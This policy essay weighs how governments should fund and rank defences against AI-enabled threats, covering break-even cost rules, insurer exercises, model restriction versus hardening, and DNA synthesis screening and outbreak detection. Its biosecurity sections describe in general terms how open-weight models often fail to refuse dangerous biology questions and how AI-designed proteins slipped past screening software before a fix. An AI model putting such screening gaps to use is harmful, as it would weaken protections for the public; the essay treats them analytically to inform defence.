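Defences against pandemics, cyberattacks, climate change and nuclear terrorism might each meet the break-even rule when judged separately, but it could still be a mistake for a government to pay for them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, using two imaginary disasters that would each halve people's consumption at some future date.

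In one example, society would give up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one of the disasters, but only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice is more painful for people who have already given up a large part of their income. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, either project passes the test by itself, but paying for both leaves people worse off than paying for just one.

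Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real threats, using figures they describe as very rough. Preventing a "mega-virus" was worth the cost whether they assumed moderate or strong aversion to risk. Preventing bioterrorism was also worth the cost in both cases when considered alone. When they considered the threats together, it was still worthwhile under moderate aversion but not under strong aversion, when preventing a climate catastrophe took priority.

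This is not a serious problem for most hardening. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary rule works for projects that are few and small compared with the economy, and $10 billion a year is less than 0.04% of American output. It becomes serious at the scale of Jones's 8%, or when a government approves hundreds of small programmes without adding up their costs. The method also favours defences that work against several threats, because society pays for them only once.

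### Precautions that do harm, and learning from mistakes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. The swine flu vaccine is one example. Defenses against AI-enabled threats can also do harm, for instance if screening delays legitimate medical research.

This is a reason to count those harms, and the break-even rule can include them in the cost. If the hypothetical $10 billion programme also did $3 billion of harm a year, its break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.55%. A programme whose side effects are large or unknown might fail the test. Sunstein himself accepts a margin of safety against catastrophes, as long as regulators consider what it costs.

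Lind (2026) makes a current version of the complaint in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, arguing that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Lind thinks existing laws are adequate with some modifications, and that governments should treat AI as a tool with different uses in different sectors. This is a stronger argument against a general AI law than against hardening, much of which already works sector by sector. For example, a rule that hospitals must be able to restore their records is a modification of existing health regulation. Existing law also has a gap, because the threat of prosecution may deter a company with a known address but does much less to deter an anonymous gang abroad.

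The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a deeper objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that people mostly become safer through trial and error. He thought that those who try to anticipate every danger spend heavily on threats that never arrive and still miss real ones. He preferred to build resilience, a general ability to cope with surprises, and thought anticipation made sense mainly when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Collingridge also favoured trial and error, using flexible technologies and small steps to limit the damage from mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, likewise put resilience first.

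Wildavsky's argument works well for phishing emails and minor break-ins, which happen often enough for society to learn from them, but badly for an engineered epidemic. Some lessons can come from exercises instead, as they did with Crimson Contagion. A government also has to pay for a general ability to cope before the surprise comes, just as a hospital pays for backups before it needs them. Wildavsky's view therefore supports choosing broad defences over narrow ones, but gives little reason to wait.

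### When the probability is a guess

Critics of these calculations also object that a guessed *p* can justify anything. In the invented example, an advocate who raised the damage estimate a hundredfold, to $1,000 trillion, would cut the break-even probability to 0.004% a year, or one incident in 25,000 years. Nobody could prove that the true risk was lower.

The break-even rule avoids part of this problem, because officials only have to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold. That is easy if the threshold is 40% a year or close to zero. If it is 0.4%, well-informed people could reasonably disagree, and the formula cannot settle the question. Officials would then do better to look for a cheaper version of the defence, or test how well it works, than to keep arguing about the probability. Officials who refuse to act are still guessing, because they are in effect assuming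 that the probability is below the threshold.

Officials can also ask for evidence about the other terms. Someone who claims the damage would be enormous should still have to show how the defence would reduce it. If a tiny probability of an enormous loss justifies one programme, it will justify dozens of others. The government cannot afford them all, as Martin and Pindyck show, so it has to compare them.

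An even more basic difficulty is that nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this difficulty. One group writes detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, including how each might unfold and what could limit the damage. A separate group of insurance specialists then estimates the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups repeat the process so that fewer possible disasters remain unimagined.

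Carpenter and colleagues modeled this process mathematically and found advantages in keeping the groups independent and making the scenarios detailed. "AI causes a catastrophe" is hard to judge, but a specialist can examine a scenario with eight steps and estimate how likely each one is. This detail can calm fears as well as raise them. The method still relies on human judgment about events with no track record, so its estimates are still guesses, but they are easier to check.

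### Asking insurers to price an AI disaster

The US government already runs part of such a process for terrorism. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit describe how it works and propose copying it for AI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay.

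The scenarios are specific. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer works out its losses from property damage, interrupted business and disability claims, and how much of the total the government would pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

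The Treasury could describe an AI-enabled threat, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on hospital software, in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers would bring skills that ordinary war games lack, because insurers estimate losses for a living and lose money when they are wrong. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to discourage exaggeration, since underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible disasters.

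The terrorism exercise does not fully support that last claim. The Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. The same exercise for AI would therefore improve estimates of *D* but not of *p*, unless the government added the step that *Dark Speculation* recommends. The figures would also tend to be too low, because insurers count only the claims they would pay, and many disaster losses are uninsured.

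Insurers may struggle to estimate even the damage. EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on large AI-related losses. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread worldwide and set off others, far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios. They reply that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that insurers already estimate the effects of epidemics and cyberattacks that don't involve AI. The comparison with terrorism is a little generous, since that market grew with the support of a government guarantee. But insurers would only have to estimate losses for this exercise, not sell AI insurance.

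The Treasury could get more from it by asking insurers to price each scenario with and without a proposed defence. The difference would be an estimate of *r·D*, the amount the defence would save in an incident, which most discussions of early action lack. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. At that price, an AI version would pay for itself if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stopping the government from wasting $8 billion on a defence that did not work.

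## Choosing what to build first

A government can use the break-even rule to judge whether a defence is worth its cost. Several defences may pass, but no government has enough officials, engineers and money to start them all at once. Governments also have to decide how to divide their effort between restricting AI models and strengthening the hospitals and power grids that people might use those models to attack.

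### Restricting models or hardening their targets

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as governments control nuclear material. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner is open to each of these in some role, but thinks they will fail if the goal is to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading.

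A rule for the most advanced models only has to cover a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But each capability gets cheaper over time, so a rule meant to stop novices from engineering smallpox has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because soil contains traces of uranium. Restriction can therefore lengthen the adaptation buffer, but someone still has to build defences during that time.

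Kapoor and Narayanan make a more political argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They fear that a government determined to stop AI from spreading would end up licensing models and controlling what researchers publish. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They also consider restriction brittle, because a single advance that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

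Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred precedent is software that searches other software for flaws. These tools have been better than people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they are used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier changes in hacking were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major shopping sites. The precedent is also less reassuring for a hospital with two IT staff than for a software company, which is why they want public investment. They see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but hospitals and taxpayers pay instead.

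Hardening also protects against dangers that rules on models miss. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that people can gain dangerous abilities by combining a model with other things, such as sensitive biological data. Checks on DNA orders can still stop some of these people.

### Attacks that favour the attacker

The objection to both arguments is that hardening may not be enough against engineered disease. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick. Moulange says in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that causing harm with biology takes much less effort than preventing it. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), defensive AI has shown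 promise against cyberattacks but may be poorly suited to threats where attackers have a larger advantage.

People who accept this can still disagree about what to do. Protein language models generate protein sequences much as a chatbot generates text, and nobody can reliably tell from a sequence alone whether the protein is dangerous. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, conclude that filtering the output is hopeless. They want the United States to be able to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar weakness: these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. But it concludes that most of the protection must come from controls outside the model, such as giving some versions only to vetted researchers.

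Feldman and Feldman weaken their own case by explaining why a cure is harder to design than a pathogen. A protein used as a treatment has to bind to its target, be harmless to patients and be manufacturable in bulk, and much of the data needed to design one is private or missing. If they are right, the ability to develop treatments within days may be years away, which makes delaying attackers' access more valuable in the meantime. Their argument that many protein models are already public is stronger, because restriction can protect people only from models that nobody has released yet.

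In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would face the same tests, but it also competes with companies that release open models, so he is not a neutral judge.

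Toner, Amodei, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. All of them support DNA order screening. Toner accepts modest delays before open releases, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers and thinks it is too early for stricter controls. They disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release at all, and about how much that would achieve.

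What to build first probably depends on the threat. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Training a frontier model still needs huge facilities, but running a downloaded one does not. Open models with strong hacking abilities already exist, so most of the effort on software should go into hardening it. Protection against biological threats should rely more on restrictions until better defences exist.

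Delaying a technology helps most when people use the extra time to prepare. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis, separates two benefits of slowing a technology, which are that people learn more about its dangers and that they have time to reduce them. It allows for the possibility that harms become harder to reduce as the technology spreads, which is a reason to start reducing them early. Toner concedes that even early work may fail, and does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

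### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, because a ban, like a lock, can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone.

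*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) divides the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. *Safety* technologies change the risky technology itself, like the codes added to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. *Defensive* technologies, which include most hardening, reduce the harm without changing its source. *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Post-quantum encryption is one of Sandberg's clearest examples of the approach.

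Speeding up a defence also needs less agreement than holding back a dangerous technology. If twenty laboratories could release the technology, all twenty have to refrain, and one mistaken judgement is enough to cause harm. A useful defence needs only one willing funder, even if nineteen others turn it down.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants defences that also avoid concentrating power, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines that anyone can manufacture and software that is hard to break into. If people are safer by default, he argues, governments have less reason to watch or coerce them.

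The objection Buterin found most compelling was that powerful AI might arrive in a few years, before anyone could build all this. In *d/acc* (2025), he responds by proposing two restrictions. The first is to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. He suggests extending this to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give a hospital or a power company a strong reason to secure its systems. If liability is not enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He calls both measures temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what only a supercomputer can do today. The pause is hard to reconcile with his dislike of central power, because industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from international bodies to keep working.

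### Telling a defence from a weapon

All these proposals assume that people can tell which technologies are defensive. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in a 1955 article, quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), because he thought the useful and dangerous parts of technology were too intertwined to separate for long. Even specialists can misjudge a single piece of research. Sandberg describes how Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber.

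Who has a defensive technology can matter as much as what it does. Nielsen notes that a country with a missile shield might be more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. A vaccine could help an attacker in the same way if only the attacker's side had it.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* extends this point with an invented example. A poor country has a contagious weapon but never uses it because it fears the disease will spread back across the border. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable walls against a different enemy, which also keep the disease from spreading back and so make the weapon safer to use. The essay defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and argues that this ratio is a property of a particular conflict, not of a technology. It also expresses doubt that defences will discourage many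 attackers, which is the hope behind the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*.

This criticism is strongest for rival states, but a gang that wants a ransom will not become more dangerous because a hospital has backups. Nielsen accepts that the answer is often fairly clear for existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, and worries mainly about long-term investments in new ones. A ministry can avoid much of the difficulty by judging how a specific measure, used by specific people, would work against a specific attack.

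### Five tests and four defences

Five tests can help a government decide what to build first. The first is a *long lead time*, because slower defences must be started earlier to be ready by the same date. The second is *protection against many threats*, and the third is *value without AI*, which every no-regret measure has. The fourth is *little help to attackers*, and the fifth is *a result that people can check*. Similarly, Sandberg says that technical solutions to social problems work best when they act directly on the cause and people can agree on whether they have succeeded.

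The table applies the tests to DNA order screening, indoor air cleaning (removing or killing airborne germs), automated patching (using AI to find and fix software flaws) and spare transformers (large machines that change voltage on a power grid). A score of 2 is good, 1 is partial and 0 is poor. The lead times are assumptions. A lead time of two years or less scores 0, one of more than two and up to five years scores 1, and a longer one scores 2.

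| | DNA order screening | Indoor air cleaning | Automated patching | Spare transformers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Assumed lead time** | 2 years | 8 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Long lead time | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Many threats | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value without AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Little help to attackers | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkable result | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **9** | **5** | **8** |
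| **Rank, threat in 10 years** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Rank, threat in 2 years** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Screening gets 0 for breadth because it works only when an attacker orders DNA from a supplier that checks orders. Feldman and Feldman add that screening relies on matching orders to known pathogens, and that well-resourced attackers can buy machines to make DNA themselves. Patching gets 0 for help to attackers because a tool that finds flaws to fix can also help attackers find flaws to exploit. Air cleaning loses a point on the last test because the infections it prevents are hard to count, even though cleaner air is easy to measure.

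If the threat is ten years away, all four defences can be ready in time, so the total score determines the order. Air cleaning and transformers come first. The one-point gap between them means little, but both are well ahead of the other two. A ministry could postpone patching for several years and still finish before the threat arrived, but it would go without its protection against ordinary criminals in the meantime.

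If the threat is two years away, only patching and screening can be finished in time, so they move to the top. Screening would barely be finished, and only if the rules were already drafted, since the US policy needed 29 months. Air cleaning comes third because a quarter of the work could be done in time, starting with hospitals. No transformers would arrive within two years, but ordering them could still be worthwhile because an attack might come in the fifth year instead of the third.

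The totals leave out cost and the size of the disaster, both of which the break-even rule includes. Screening may be worth funding despite its low score if it is cheap and has even a modest chance of stopping an engineered epidemic. A government might also give one test more weight than another.

A government also has to plan without knowing when an attack will become possible, and the timing will probably differ between threats. For hacking, assuming even two years to prepare is too generous. For biology, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that there is a serious risk of a major one over a few years. A cautious government would pay for patching and screening now, and spend smaller sums on defences that take longer to build, for example by agreeing on a standard design for electrical transformers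 and reserving factory time.

### Defence research that creates new dangers

Some biologists make viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to learn how to defend against them. An accident or theft could cause the kind of epidemic the research is meant to prevent. Sandberg suggests putting more effort into vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses.

AI makes the problem harder to avoid. Feldman and Feldman want the government to collect laboratory data on how viruses, antibodies and the immune system interact, so that models can learn to design treatments. They acknowledge that models that help discover drugs could also help design pathogens. The government would have to control who could use the most sensitive data and models, so a large defence programme in biology needs some restrictions of its own.

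A successful defence can also provoke a response. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity* warns against narrow countermeasures, partly because a weapons scientist may get a bigger budget to find a way round them. It advises defenders not to start an arms race unless they expect to win. This is another reason to prefer air cleaning, which works against many airborne diseases, over a treatment for just one.

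### Resilience as a reason to relax safeguards

People can use good defences to justify taking more risks with models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes societal resilience in the decision about an open release, because a society that can absorb more harm can accept more exposure. The framework also notes that defenders can run and adapt an open model, which lowers the overall risk only if their defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access.

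Nobody can yet measure resilience well enough to rely on this principle, though it is reasonable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to be optimistic about it. The framework's list of relevant factors includes public education about misinformation, which would not help stop a virus. A national average could also hide the hospitals with the weakest security, the ones criminals would look for.

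An open release is also permanent, but a parliament can cut the budget for defences the following year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation should "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the models. A developer that cites a country's defences to justify a release should at least have to show that those defences are already in use and work against the specific attack its model could assist.

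## Building defences against engineered disease

AI models now answer hard questions about viruses better than most virologists, but in the largest laboratory trial so far they made little difference to what beginners could do. How urgently a government needs new disease defences depends partly on which finding better indicates the risk.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a common test of this kind, experts averaged 22.1% even with internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices scored about 5% on the same test with the internet alone and about 28% with AI.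 Novices with AI therefore did at least as well as a typical expert on this written test, though the comparison is rough because the experts answered only questions from their own fields.

SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, combines several such tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The tasks range from solving laboratory problems to writing code that runs laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows the index rising clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions. The rise is not always steep. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models.

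### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The research group Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best AI models of the time as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous biology. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer.

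Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI users tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But so few people finished that the true effect could be anything from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

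One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill people gain only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' notebooks and chats that frequent bad advice from the AI models was another cause. In one task, 56 AI users had been counted as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate among those 29 was 41%, rather than the 21% that had made practical skill look like the obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

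Current AI models still have trouble choosing the next step in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked each to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not see which part mattered. A report by Google and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall).

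Trained biologists may be the greater worry, since they need less help, but the evidence on them is thinner. In Anthropic's test of its Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a written planning exercise with the model and 37% without it, though none of the plans was fully workable. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that scientists carrying out GPT-5's suggestions made a routine procedure 79 times more efficient. OpenAI chose that procedure because success was easy to measure, but most laboratory work is messier. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial comparing experts with and without AI.

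Test scores cannot establish how dangerous AI is in practice. A test gives the model a well-framed question, but an attacker would also have to obtain materials, notice mistakes and avoid being caught. The 2025 trial cannot establish it either, because it tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old. A health ministry should assume that AI is lowering the skill an attacker needs, though nobody has measured by how much.

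Society should not count on AI models to refuse dangerous requests. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed models refused almost all dangerous biology questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability.

### Screening DNA orders

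When a supplier of DNA or RNA screens an order, software compares the order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order, and the company verifies who the customer is and what the material is for.

Good screening software is available free, so the main cost is specialists' time. That cost was already a problem in 2009, when two large suppliers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. The check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

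The worry began in 2002, when scientists in New York State made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That December an American advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed that scientists with federal grants buy only from suppliers that met them.

The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it could update guidance faster than a law and would not need a new regulator. HHS, the US health department, issued the guidance in October 2010, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the first of its kind from any national government. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, Edward You (2026) recalls representing the FBI in the discussions. He writes that the group worked hard to determine which sequences were dangerous but did much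 less to address what customers intended to do with them.

A 2015 study found that most suppliers followed the voluntary screening guidance, and large companies had formed their own consortium with shared rules. But smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently, and the guidance became outdated. The government began a review in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and published new guidance in 2023.

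The first binding requirement came on 29 April 2024, in a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would have to screen orders of 200 or more nucleotides, the single letters of the genetic code, from 26 April 2025, and orders of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered that the framework be revised or replaced within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be in full force in October 2027. The 50-nucleotide rule will therefore take full effect about a year later than under the original framework, and almost 21 years after the advisory board proposed using federal money to enforce screening.

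No known attack with synthetic DNA forced the federal government to act on screening, so this is an example of early action. It is also a warning about policy lag, because for most of two decades few politicians were interested, even though the problem and the solution were both well known. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022.

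### What the new American policy requires

From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a *verified screener*, a screening service that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. Suppliers must also check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

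Verification is the biggest improvement. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance under the 2024 framework. NIST will now set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This matters because a supplier sees only its own orders and may miss a pattern across several companies.

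The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

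Several weaknesses remain. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and a future president could revise the policy.

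AI has also made screening harder, because a protein designed by AI can work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. In October 2025, a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers tested the screening software that suppliers use. Before a fix, one program flagged only 23% of the AI-designed sequences. Afterwards, the programs flagged an average of 97% of the sequences most likely to work. The two figures do not cover exactly the same sequences, but the improvement was large and required a software update rather than a new law.

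Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may need further fixes as AI agents improve. Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this as an aid to screening. The mark would help only with designs from tools that add it, and someone with bad intentions would look for a tool that doesn't.

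### Buyers the policy does not reach

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for the checks.

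Two bills in Congress would close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private suppliers. H.R. 10197 followed in the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, with binding rules within a year. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

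Mandatory screening has unusual support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed a letter calling for it (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Some of this support is self-interested. The AI companies would bear little of the cost, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can favour large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Free software and public standards reduce that risk.

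Britain and the European Union have taken different routes:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Policy of November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Proposed law of December 2025 |
| **Who must screen** | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Nobody; screening is voluntary | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
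| **Penalty** | Loss of research funding | None | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| **Timing** | Full force in October 2027 | Already published | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The European proposal is the strongest as written, since it covers private buyers and would punish suppliers directly. It is also the least certain, because the EU has not adopted it and national governments would have to enforce it. Britain's guidance is already in place, but the government cannot compel suppliers to follow it.

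A law in one country can still influence suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans make 30% to 40% of world purchases, so a foreign company that wants those customers has a reason to screen. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen.

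Monrad and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to recognise a dangerous order in realistic tests. If the second target applied to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop such an order. That would strongly deter attackers who had to choose a supplier at random, but not those who could find out which suppliers were careless. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and company disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, though it makes it harder for the public to see whether screening works.

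### Finding an outbreak early

Screening cannot stop an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way, so the next defence is to detect the disease quickly. People shed many viruses before they see a doctor, and some people never see one. Laboratories can look for traces of a virus in sewage, where one sample covers a whole neighbourhood, or in nasal swabs from arriving air passengers.

British laboratories, which routinely test sewage for polio, found the virus in London in spring 2022. Health officials offered extra vaccine to children under ten, and nobody was reported paralysed. In New York State, doctors discovered the virus that July, after it had paralysed a young man. Laboratories then tested sewage they had stored for COVID-19 monitoring and found polio in samples from months earlier, which nobody had previously tested for the virus.

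Sewage monitoring fails mainly because most tests look for one known pathogen and may miss an engineered virus. *Metagenomic sequencing* can detect unknown viruses because it reads genetic material from everything in a sample. It costs more, because a new virus makes up a tiny part of that material and labs have to sequence a lot of it to find the virus. Someone also has to judge whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

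Swabs from travellers can be more informative per sample because they contain less unrelated material. The US disease control agency, the CDC, began collecting them from volunteers at a few airports in September 2021. The programme found one form of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 six weeks before anyone else in the country reported it. This was the best result from its early months, but laboratories already had good tests for the virus.

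CDC's sewage monitoring programme began in September 2020 and took about two years to reach more than 1,000 sites. It cost about $125 million in 2025, very little compared with the damage a pandemic does. The Belfer Center recommends a national system with legal targets for how much of the population it covers and how quickly it detects an outbreak. It also proposes a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically, which would address the funding gap that the Crimson Contagion exercise exposed in 2019.

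Suppose a new virus is spreading in a large city, and the total number of people infected doubles every five days. Suppose also that hospitals would notice something unusual after 16,000 infections, while sewage monitoring would detect the virus after 1,000. Sewage monitoring would then detect the outbreak four doublings, or 20 days, earlier.

Suppose also that officials need ten days after detection to slow the spread. By then the total will have doubled twice more, to 4,000 infections with monitoring or 64,000 without it. If 1% of infected people die, 40 of those already infected will die with monitoring, or 640 without it.

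Officials gain nothing from the early warning if they spend 20 days confirming the sewage result. Speed matters even more with a faster virus. If infections doubled every two and a half days, monitoring would give only ten days' warning, and the total would still reach 16,000 with the same ten-day response.

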